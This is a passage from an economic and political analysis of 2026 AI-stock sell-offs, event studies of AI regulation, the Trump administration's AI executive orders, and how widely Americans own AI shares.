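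The American market as a whole hardly moved. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index with many technology companies, closed down 0.56% and the S&P 500 closed down 0.48%. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, according to Choe's Associated Press article *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026).

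Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, which are among the biggest spenders on AI, even rose that day, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*. Communication services, the S&P 500 sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.79%, while the technology sector lost 1.67%.

If investors had thought a slowdown would mainly postpone the profits from AI, as the delay formula assumes, shares in Meta and Alphabet should have fallen too, since both are spending heavily in the hope of earning them. Roytburg suggests that investors had begun to distinguish the companies that need AI spending to continue from those that could profit by cutting it. A slowdown agreed by all the leading developers would let each of them buy fewer chips without falling behind. Free cash flow was so low by 2026 that the savings could be worth more to a cloud company than releasing its next model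 earlier.

If so, some of what chipmakers' shareholders lost that day went to shareholders in the chipmakers' customers. Someone whose retirement fund tracks the whole market owned both kinds of share and lost about half a percent. A government that worries about voters' savings has much less to fear from such a loss than Nvidia's fall alone would suggest. South Korea, whose main index fell 3.3%, is more exposed because it has the suppliers but not the large American buyers.

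Even the half-percent fall was not all due to the slowdown calls. Oil had risen above $105 a barrel after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had briefly touched 5%, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. News like this tends to lower share prices, but it does little to explain why Nvidia fell while Meta rose. SoftBank had a separate problem because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027, which would delay a large payout to early investors.

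The fall also cannot show how much a real slowdown would cost, because nobody knows how likely investors thought one was. No government had proposed a rule, and President Trump rejected the calls the same day. If the weekend's news raised the chance of an effective slowdown by 10 percentage points, Nvidia's fall implies that investors expected a slowdown to destroy a third of the company's value. If the news raised the chance by 30 points, the implied loss is 11%. Both figures are well above the 2.4% for a 90-day delay, which suggests that investors expected lost chip orders or a much longer delay.

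### November 5, 2026

The second fall was far larger. In the midterm elections of November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress and voters in several states backed limits on data centers. Two days later the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (Nam, 2026), published by NPR, gives the usual explanation, which is that investors feared Congress and the states would crack down on AI and data centers.

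The table compares that day with September 14 and the partial recovery on November 6. The figures come from the reports by The News International, Xinhua, Roytburg and Stanciuc, and from CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) and Mollman's *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (2026).

| | September 14 | November 5 | November 6 |
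|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (chips) | −3.3% | −9.3% | about +3% |
| AMD (chips) | −4% | −17.3% | about +11% |
| Micron (memory chips) | −5.3% | −17% | +5% |
| Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet | rose | −2% to −4% | Meta and Alphabet rose |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −4.4% | +0.3% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.6% | −5.5% | +1.1% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −0.3% | −3.4% | −0.5% |

The timing fits the usual explanation poorly. Investors knew the main results by Wednesday morning, and that day the Dow, an average of thirty large companies, rose 3%, its best performance after a midterm election since 1982. If investors had feared the new Congress, share prices would normally have fallen at once.

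But the Dow is a poor measure of how AI suppliers did on Wednesday. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) describes a broad fall in technology shares that day, which the largest cloud companies escaped. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, a "neocloud" (a smaller company that borrows to build data centers and rents out the computers), was down 9% during Thursday's trading and 18% over two days. It must therefore have lost about 10% on Wednesday. Investors began selling the companies most exposed to data-center limits as soon as they knew the results, and the selling spread on Thursday.

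Some of the news in between was about the vote. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, told a conference on Wednesday that building data centers in the United States was "going to be harder". On Thursday the analyst Dan Ives, who is usually optimistic about technology shares, wrote that at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the country would now not go ahead. He also expected growth in capital spending to peak in 2027, not 2028 or 2029.

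The pattern of losses fits a fear of fewer data centers, too. Besides the chipmakers, the data-center operators Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN each fell more than 14% during the day, and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, closed down 7.5%. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost between 2% and 4%, less than the S&P 500. A general scare about the economy would not obviously make AMD fall five times as much as Microsoft, and Thursday's economic news was fairly good, with fewer people filing for unemployment benefits and productivity growing faster than economists expected.

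So the election probably did cause a large part of the fall, but this doesn't show that investors feared safety regulation, because the measures they had in mind were mainly limits on data centers. The incoming governor of Texas had promised to stop approving new data centers until the state had protections for electricity and water, and Mollman cites an estimate by the bank Wells Fargo that 27% of the data-center capacity planned in the United States is in Texas. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the capacity expected in 2028 at risk. The investors and analysts Reuters quoted worried about permits, electricity, water and high share prices, and none of them mentioned tests or licenses for AI models.

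Bans on building data centers directly reduce chip orders, whereas a developer that has to test a model for 60 days still needs the computers to run it afterwards. Share price movements on November 5 are reasonable evidence that investors expect data-center limits to be costly, but almost no evidence that they expect the same of testing, disclosure or licensing rules.

Investors also had reasons to sell besides the election. AI-linked shares had been falling for weeks before it. *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (The News International, 2026) attributes the Nasdaq Composite's 2.58% fall on October 22 to the cost of AI infrastructure. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that Alphabet had its worst day on record a week later, and that Intel lost 29% the day after that. By then the Nasdaq was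 ending its worst month in more than a year. Reuters adds that investors doubted whether AI spending would pay off and had worried about the neoclouds' financing since US interest rates rose in late summer. CoreWeave and Nebius, another neocloud, had lost at least half their value since October 6.

These worries made the election news more damaging. For the made-up company with revenue worth 100 and debts of 70, a one-year delay cuts the share value by a third. If investors had already marked its revenue down to 80, its shares would be worth 10, and the same delay would cut that by about three-quarters. On November 5 the price of insurance against a default by CoreWeave rose to a record. The same vote would probably have caused a smaller fall a year earlier, when the big spenders had more cash and the neoclouds could borrow more cheaply.

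These causes would be hard to separate with an event study. Suppose Nvidia has a β of 1.5 against the S&P 500 and no drift. On September 14 the market's fall predicts a loss of 0.7%, which leaves an abnormal return of −2.6%. On November 5 it predicts a loss of 6.6%, which leaves −2.7%. By this measure the two days were about equally bad for Nvidia, although its shares fell almost three times as far on the second. The measure is unreliable because Nvidia was itself the largest single cause of the S&P 500's fall on November 5. An analyst would do better to compare AI suppliers with companies that have no connection to AI, and to include Wednesday as well as Thursday. The longer window would also reduce the apparent damage to the whole market, since part of Thursday's fall only reversed Wednesday's gains.

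On Friday, November 6, the Nasdaq Composite regained about a fifth of Thursday's loss. AMD recovered about half of its fall and Nvidia just under a third. Ives told Newsweek that investors had "dramatically overreacted" and were behaving as if the election would end the buildout. One day of recovery is weak evidence that he was right, partly because President Trump promised on Friday to keep backing AI construction, which could have raised prices even if Thursday's sell-off was justified.

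### Studies of actual rules

The events of September 14 and November 5 were not decisions about safety rules. Researchers have published a few event studies of laws and orders aimed at AI itself, mostly in Europe.

The most detailed study concerns a ban. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until April 28. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used the ban, which was a surprise and applied in only one country, to estimate what the technology was worth to companies that use it. They ranked industries by how much of their work a chatbot could do and compared the returns of the most and least exposed. The most exposed group did 1.5% worse over three days and about 5.5% worse over the whole ban.

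Bertomeu and colleagues matched the Italian companies with others of similar size and profitability in the same industries elsewhere in Europe, in case shares in AI-related industries were falling across the continent at the time. This raised the estimated loss for exposed Italian companies to about 9%. They also looked at August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt, and found no similar pattern, so it is unlikely that the exposed companies simply suffer from any bad news about Italy.

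A 9% loss is very large for a four-week interruption, since postponing all of a company's profits by four weeks lowers its value by less than 1% under the delay formula. Exposed shares did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors may have expected more trouble with privacy rules. That is plausible, but the estimate may also include the effects of other events that affected these companies in April 2023.

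As on September 14, the visible losses fell on particular companies, and the value of the Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. Bertomeu and colleagues think large listed companies may have gained a little protection from smaller rivals that would have used the chatbot to compete with them. They also warn that it is hard to know how the whole market would have performed without the ban.

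*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (International Monetary Fund, 2026) is an event study of the days around the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the European Union's AI Act, the first broad law on AI. Companies with a strong presence in the EU and fast hiring for AI work earned higher returns than others. The effect was stronger for companies with experience of complying with regulation and for AI uses that the proposal classed as high-risk. The study's explanation is that companies used to European rules expected to cope with the new ones better than their competitors. These companies later earned a growing share of their revenue in the EU when their rivals had less of a presence there.

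This result compares companies with one another, so it doesn't show whether AI-linked shares as a group rose or fell. It is also limited because the proposal came in April 2021, before the AI boom, and dealt mainly with uses of AI in areas such as hiring and credit, not with frontier models. Still, the result suggests that a strict rule can raise the value of companies that are well prepared for it.

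In a smaller study, *Yapay Zeka Yasasının Pay Getirileri Üzerindeki Etkisi*, Elbir Mermer (2025) examined how shares of 31 technology companies listed in Istanbul responded to the European Parliament's approval of the act on March 13, 2024. Elbir Mermer estimated the shares' normal returns over 239 trading days and looked for abnormal returns in the eleven days centered on the vote. Average abnormal returns were statistically significant on the fifth day before the vote and the first four days after it, but not on the day itself. Elbir Mermer concludes that the law moved these shares, but the evidence is thin. European negotiators had agreed on the text in December 2023, so the vote was hardly news, and shares in one sector of one national market tend to move together for local reasons. The significant result five days before the vote suggests that something else was moving prices.

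Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, followed news over ten years instead of a few days. Shen sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risks into types of harm and measured how strongly each American share responds to unexpected news of each type. Only one type was reliably connected with average returns. Shares that do well when this news increases earned about 0.5% a month more than shares that do badly, after standard adjustments.

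The peaks in news labelled "misinformation" came mostly from stories about policy, including the EU AI Act, American executive orders, state laws and voluntary safety commitments. Shen suggests that such stories make future policy clearer, and that companies with high investment benefit when uncertainty falls. If that is right, a new rule can help some investors even when it costs money, because they no longer have to fear something worse. However, Shen reached this interpretation after seeing the results, and the news data mix new laws with voluntary promises, so they cannot separate the effect of strict rules from that of mild ones.

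*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) studies technical progress rather than regulation. It compares companies around the release dates of major AI models and finds evidence that some shares are especially sensitive to AI developments. A rule that delayed releases would presumably affect those shares most, but the study does not test this.

There seems to be no published event study of any US executive order on AI or of SB 1047, California's bill on safety testing for the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The executive orders have drawn only commentary. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models. In *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order*, Ehsan (2026) told investors that the order had removed the risk of compulsory approval before release and so protected the release schedules of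 Nvidia and Microsoft, but did not measure whether any share price rose as a result.

A study of that order might well have found no effect even if Ehsan was right. By the delay formula, a compulsory 30-day review would cost 0.8% of a company's value. If investors had thought a review 50% likely beforehand, its removal should have raised prices by 0.4%. AI-linked shares often move by several percent in a day for unrelated reasons, and averaging over many companies helps little because their shares move together. The rules governments most often consider, those on the lower rungs of the ladder, probably have effects too small for this method to detect, so a government that adopted one would be unlikely to see a fall in share prices that anyone could confidently attribute to it.

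## Did the boom shape what the Trump administration did on AI safety?

Officials may expect a mild safety rule to hurt share prices far more than investors expect. President Donald Trump's administration made several decisions about AI rules between November 2025 and November 2026, and its officials often defended them by citing investment and growth. Politicians choose their public reasons partly to persuade people, so it helps to compare what these officials said with reports of how they reached each decision.

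### The December 2025 order

In late 2025 the administration wanted federal law to override state laws on AI, which is known as pre-emption. On November 18, Trump wrote on social media that AI investment was helping make the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world, but that state overregulation threatened "this Growth Engine". The Washington Examiner's *Trump bemoans 'woke AI' in urging 'one federal standard' for technology* (2025) quotes the post, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) adds that Trump suggested putting a national standard into a defense bill.

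Six days later, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession. He had to explain the next day that he was not proposing to rescue AI companies with public money, according to Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025).

Congress had not passed a national standard by December 11, when Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). An executive order cannot cancel state laws, so this one put pressure on the states in other ways. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and deny some broadband funding to the states that had them. It also asked Trump's advisers to draft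 a law that would replace conflicting state rules with a "minimally burdensome" federal framework.

Speakers at the signing emphasized economic growth. Trump said that AI could make up 50% or 60% of the economy for a time, and that much of the "trillions of dollars of construction" under way would halt without the order, according to Rev's transcript of the event, *AI Executive Order*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent predicted that AI would be the largest single source of economic growth. Senator Ted Cruz argued that light regulation of the internet in the 1990s had helped the American economy pull ahead of Europe's. Trump also said that the stock market had reached a record that day, but he credited his election and his tariffs.

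The same speakers talked just as much about China. Trump expected only one country to win the AI race, and Bessent called the race "pass/fail". When a reporter asked Trump whether he worried more about the race or about AI's threat to humanity, he answered "Both", then returned to talking about the economy and the construction that might stop.

Trump also had an ideological complaint. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet about the order, repeats more of his November statement. After the sentence about the growth engine, Trump accuses some states of producing "Woke AI" and warns that China will catch up unless the country has a single standard. The statement does not show which of these reasons mattered most.

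Concern about investment explains Trump's speeches better than it explains the details of the order. Trump spoke as if companies would need approval from 50 states to build, but most state AI laws concern what models do, not where data centers go. The order also called for the proposed federal law to leave state laws on data-center infrastructure in place, apart from general permitting reforms. If the administration had mainly wanted to protect investment, it would have targeted those laws first. Perhaps its officials thought overriding local decisions about land, power and water would be too unpopular. The only state law the order names is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which is not a safety regulation.

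### The order cancelled on May 21, 2026

Sacks left his government post in March 2026 but kept advising the White House. On May 3 he wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" and that AI had accounted for 75% of economic growth in the first quarter. Bove (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, shows how official figures produce a number this large. Investment in information equipment, software and research contributed 1.52 percentage points of the economy's 2% growth. But much of that software and research is unrelated to AI, and the calculation, unlike Furman's much smaller estimate, does not subtract imported equipment. Sacks was therefore telling the administration that growth depended far more on AI than the better estimates imply.

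By then some officials had a new reason to want a safety rule. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* that Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about the model. Officials from several departments then spent weeks negotiating an executive order.

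A leaked draft shows that it would have required little. Most of the text told government agencies to improve their own computer security, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release, so that officials and trusted partners could find and fix vulnerabilities. The National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to qualify. The draft also stated that nothing in the part on model access authorized compulsory licensing. This is voluntary testing, one step above disclosure on the ladder of safety rules.

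The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on May 21. It called the ceremony off about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already on their way.

Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI was bringing in "tremendous numbers of jobs" and that the order "could have been a blocker". He therefore mentioned a benefit of the boom, but he put competition with China first and, in the remarks Nextgov quotes, did not mention share prices.

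Reporters agree that Sacks played a central part. Officials had believed he would accept the order, but he called Trump that morning without telling the White House staff. By Frazier and Rozenshtein's account, he passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review would become licensing in practice, slow American developers and give China the lead. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, adds that Sacks worried that a future administration might make the review compulsory.

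The role of other executives is disputed. Kahn describes similar calls from Elon Musk and from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) also reports that both men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk says that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta says the same of Zuckerberg's conversation. One of Axios' sources said that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Some of Nextgov's sources attributed it to several chief executives being unable to come.

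The order also had powerful supporters. Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted Trump to sign, and Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. A few days earlier, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other prominent Trump supporters had asked him for a much stricter policy of compulsory testing and approval. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about the dangers of AI, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release.

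The government's economic officials were divided over the order, though they would be expected to lead the opposition if concern for growth had decided the matter. Bessent, whose job includes watching over financial markets, favored it. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, which coordinates the president's economic policy, had suggested a week earlier that the administration would license AI models much as it licenses drugs. Semafor reports that other officials at the council sided with the industry figures who opposed the order.

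Bessent's position is understandable. Even a government that cared only about the boom could reasonably have signed, because an AI-assisted attack on banks could do far more economic damage than a voluntary review. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that unclear risks may also make large companies hesitate to use the latest models.

It could also have refused if it believed what Sacks was saying about licensing. A developer that dislikes a voluntary review can ignore it, so the direct loss to shareholders should be close to zero however large the boom is. But a compulsory 90-day wait would cost shareholders about $440 billion under the delay formula, assuming AI-linked shares worth $18 trillion. An official who saw a one-in-five chance of the voluntary review becoming compulsory would expect a loss of $88 billion. This is the most plausible way the size of the boom could have raised the stakes of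 such a mild order. However, published accounts of Sacks's call mention innovation, licensing and China, but not the stock market.

### The order of June 2

Twelve days later, Trump signed a text that Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls nearly identical to the leaked draft. LaCasse found one significant change, a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. The signed version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), counts the 30 days back from when a developer plans to share the model with other trusted partners, which may be before its public release.

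According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the review voluntary, although some others wanted it to be compulsory. Axios also reports that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for the clause that rules out licensing. That clause was already in the May draft, so opponents cannot have won it as a concession by stopping the first order.

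WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* gives the fullest account of the reversal. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, worked with Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to revive the proposal. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Trump approved the new version on the evening of June 1, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone. WIRED's sources say he felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day review. Some companies had wanted 14 days, according to Gulf News.

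The boom is a poor explanation for this change of mind. Investment plans and share prices would have had to change a great deal in twelve days to move Trump from refusing to signing. Rivalry with China and Trump's general dislike of regulation are poor explanations for the same reason, since neither is likely to have weakened in that time. However, the length of the review had changed, and so had the balance of people pressing Trump for a decision.

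The shorter period is consistent with worry about what delay would cost AI companies. For the official who saw a one-in-five chance of compulsion, a 30-day period would cut the expected loss from $88 billion to $30 billion. Someone worried about China would also prefer the shorter period, because it would give Chinese developers less time to catch up while American ones waited. Developers also had practical reasons to prefer it. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months. With 90-day reviews, the government might have had to examine all six at once.

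### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

The head of Google DeepMind also joined the September 12 calls for a slowdown. Trump responded the next day that the government could "put up guardrails", but he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not come about, and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

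On Monday, September 14, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Chipmakers' shares fell that day, but he had dismissed the warnings on Sunday, so he was not reacting to a fall, though he may have expected one.

Later that month Trump had a chance to limit American and Chinese developers together. Before meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, on September 24, he said that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). He said China wanted the same. Bessent had been more interested in an agreement. In June, one of WIRED's sources had said that signing the domestic order would let Bessent explore a similar arrangement with China.

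On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that Trump saw AI at least partly as a security problem. The task force places no requirements on developers, so it does not belong on the ladder of safety rules, but it was unexpected because Trump had called the danger a hoax three weeks before. The steepest falls in AI-linked shares came later in October and in November, so they cannot have prompted the announcement. A more likely cause is public alarm after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned in September that AI could end the world.

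Trump also changed his approach to data centers before the midterm elections. In August he wrote that communities that rejected them risked becoming "backwards and poor". In October he suggested that companies could win communities over by paying them a "dividend", as Mollman recounts.

When AI-linked shares crashed on November 5, two days after the elections, Trump blamed the Democrats' victory and told Americans it had reduced the value of their 401(k) retirement accounts. The next day he said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI, and wrote that only foolish leaders would refuse the riches that data centers bring.

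These posts are the best evidence that Trump connects AI policy with the stock market and with voters' savings. They may also complicate the argument about structural dependence, because a president who can blame a crash on opponents loses fewer votes over it. He therefore has less to fear from a crash that follows someone else's rules than from one that follows his own. But Trump was arguing about data centers, and he did not claim that tests for dangerous models had made anyone poorer.

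In a CBS interview broadcast on November 8, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails". He was open to working with Democrats on them as long as regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

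### Comparing four explanations

Rivalry with China, ideology, personal access to the president, and concern about markets and growth can each explain part of this record. These explanations lead to different predictions, and each is hard to reconcile with at least one event.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Markets and growth | Trump resists a rule more when it threatens more AI wealth and investment | He cancelled an order with almost no direct cost, which his Treasury secretary wanted |
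| Rivalry with China | He accepts rules that cause no delay, or that bind China too | He sought no agreement on AI at the September summit |
| Ideology | He opposes government control of AI companies whatever the market does | He signed the June order, and the White House restricted the spread of Mythos |
| Personal access | His decisions change with the people who reach him | He rejected a slowdown that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported |

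China is the reason Trump gives most consistently, from the December signing to the November interview. If China were the main obstacle, a joint agreement would be attractive, because it could slow both countries without changing who leads. Trump may have thought that China would cheat, or that a country in the lead should not bargain. Both are reasonable objections, but he raised neither in his remark before the summit, which implied that both sides were content to have no limits.

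The argument about China may also stand in for an argument about money. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, points out that companies and their allies have used the idea of an AI race since the mid-2010s to resist regulation, including a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. The argument is therefore useful to companies whether or not it is true. Still, Trump may sincerely believe both that China is dangerous and that AI is making America rich.

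Ideology explains well why his position has stayed steady. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, before much of the rise in AI spending. Partisan suspicion adds to the dislike of rules. Romoser and colleagues report that Sacks and others accused Coxon of working with nonprofit groups that Republicans regard as hostile to the industry, which Coxon denied.

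But the administration's actions do not fit a general objection to government interference. On the day Trump cancelled the May order, the government announced that it was taking stakes in more technology companies to support quantum computing, as Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) notes. According to Kahn, the White House had also stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, on national security grounds. In practice, the administration imposed something like a license for a single model, without any published rule. Trump seems to dislike binding general rules more than he dislikes using government power over particular companies.

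Access to Trump best explains what happened between May 21 and June 2. Sacks reached Trump and the order stopped, then Wiles and Bessent organized a meeting and the order went ahead. In September, however, the heads of the leading AI companies publicly asked for a slowdown, and Trump turned them down within a day. Sacks again favored minimal regulation, so access could still explain the refusal if it matters only for people Trump already agrees with, or if Sacks's access counts for more than Musk's. Both are possible, but an explanation that allows for either could fit almost any decision, because each side usually has a supporter close to the president.

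Wiles's departure is a better test of whether access matters. Trump announced on November 8 that Stephen Miller would replace her as chief of staff, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026). If access matters as much as the events of May and June suggest, the White House should become harder to persuade about safety rules unless Miller plays the same part she did. The rejection of robust regulation eleven days after the announcement fits that prediction, but it also fits everything Trump had said on the subject before she left.

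Concern about growth probably mattered most in December 2025. Trump opened his November post with it, officials repeated it at the signing, and it would have been much less persuasive when AI investment was small. It mattered less in May, when Trump brought up jobs only after China and economic officials were on both sides. The boom may still have indirectly influenced the decision to cancel the May draft, by giving the order's opponents a reason to treat even a voluntary review as dangerous. But given his record and Sacks's phone call, Trump might well have cancelled it even in a year of ordinary technology investment.

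### Did falling share prices soften the language?

Trump made his remark about guardrails three days after the crash of November 5, but the timing does not clearly show that he became more willing to regulate because there was less AI wealth to protect. Concern about markets could push a president either way after a crash. A lasting fall leaves less to lose, so resistance to rules should weaken. In the first days, however, a president might instead reassure investors, because indebted companies are then most vulnerable to more bad news. Trump's promise on November 6 to support AI completely looks like reassurance, and he made the guardrails remark only two days later. Concern about markets can explain both statements in hindsight, but it would not have predicted either one.

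The election is a stronger rival explanation. CBS News reports that Republicans had just lost more than 40 seats in the House and at least seven in the Senate, and any new AI law would now need Democratic votes. A president in that position has good reason to sound cooperative even if share prices are rising. The election also helped cause the crash, so we can't tell from the timing of the remark which of the two prompted it.

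The language was not very new either. Trump had said in September that the government could put up guardrails, and in December 2025 that he worried about AI's threat to humanity as well as about China. In November he was friendlier and no longer dismissed people who warned of the danger, but he named no rule that he would accept. Reuters noted that it was unclear how open he was. A preference for guardrails without robust regulation is compatible with the voluntary testing he had approved in June, before AI companies suffered the autumn's losses.

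## Who in politics has money in AI, and does it change how they act?

Trump's complaint that the November crash had shrunk Americans' retirement accounts works best on voters who own shares. Lawmakers, officials, campaign donors and the federal government also have money in AI, which may give them a financial reason to resist safety rules.

### What voters own

The Motley Fool's *How many Americans own stock?* reports that the share of American adults who own stock directly, through a fund or in a retirement account fell from 62% in April 2025 to 58% in April 2026, according to Gallup's annual survey. In the Federal Reserve's three-yearly survey of family finances, the share of families owning stock in some form fell from 58% in 2022 to 56% in 2025 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*). Neither survey suggests that the AI boom has given many more voters a stake in the market.

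The AI boom has raised the value of shares people already owned. Shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

Stock ownership is very unequal. Gallup's *What Percentage of Americans Own Stock?* reports that 87% of adults in households earning $100,000 or more own stock, compared with 28% in households earning less than $50,000. Federal Reserve figures in FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* show that families between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth held 11.6% of shares and funds in early 2026, down from 21% in mid-2002. The poorer half held 1.1%, which leaves about 87% for the top tenth. These figures exaggerate the inequality somewhat. They leave out retirement accounts, where many workers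 keep their only shares, as Liverance (2026) explains in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead*.

The table gives a rough estimate of what a safety rule might cost a typical owner. It assumes that a family holds an index fund with a quarter of its value in the seven AI companies Furman tracks, and that the rule lowers those companies' value by as much as the delay formula implies. The holdings are medians from the 2022 survey. The middle one is from The Motley Fool and the others are from 24/7 Wall St.'s *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (2026).

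| Typical share-owning family | Holding | Loss from a 90-day wait | Loss from a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half by income | $12,600 | $75 | $300 |
| All owners | $52,000 | $310 | $1,240 |
| Top tenth by income | $608,000 | $3,650 | $14,400 |

Share prices have risen since 2022, so the losses would be larger now. The middle family would still lose far less from a 90-day wait than from the S&P 500's 4.4% fall on November 5, which would have reduced the same holding by about $2,300. Families without shares would lose nothing directly, although some of their members might lose jobs if shareholders spent less.

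The number of votes a government loses therefore depends on who bears the investment losses as well as on their total. A trillion dollars lost mainly by the richest tenth will probably anger fewer voters than the same sum spread evenly. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that a growing minority of families seem to be in financial stress. These families are likely to care more about wages and prices than about Nvidia's shares. Share ownership can't explain why the parties differ over AI rules, because Gallup finds that Democrats and Republicans own shares at similar rates.

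### Experiments that gave people shares

People who own shares tend to be richer and better educated than those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups' opinions reveals little about the effect of ownership. Two experiments solved this problem by assigning assets at random.

For *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters about six weeks before the March 2015 election. They offered 1,036 of them assets worth $50 or $100, tied to Israeli or Palestinian share prices, and used the rest as a control group. Participants decided each week whether to buy or sell part of their holding, and answered political questions in separate surveys that they did not connect with the trading.

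In the control group, 36% voted for right-wing parties, which were skeptical of peace talks with the Palestinians, and 25% voted for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart them. The offer of assets lowered the right's share by 4–5 percentage points and raised the left's by 4–6 points. The effect on voting intentions lasted at least a year.

Trading seems to have changed participants' views about the country's interests. They paid more attention to the economy and expected it to gain more from a peace agreement, and these two changes account for about 30% of the effect on support for peace initiatives. Participants don't seem to have been voting to protect their investments, although peace talks tend to raise Israeli and Palestinian share prices. The effect was at least as strong among people whose assets Jha and Shayo had cashed out before election day, and $50 had almost as large an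 effect as $100.

In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021), Margalit and Shayo tested how investing affects people's economic opinions. According to their summary for VoxEU, they recruited 2,700 adults in England, 60% of whom had never invested in shares, and assigned 1,560 of them to receive £50 to invest over six weeks. The main group traded shares in real companies such as Apple and Rolls-Royce. For comparison, some traded with pretend money and others traded assets tied to the results of American sports teams.

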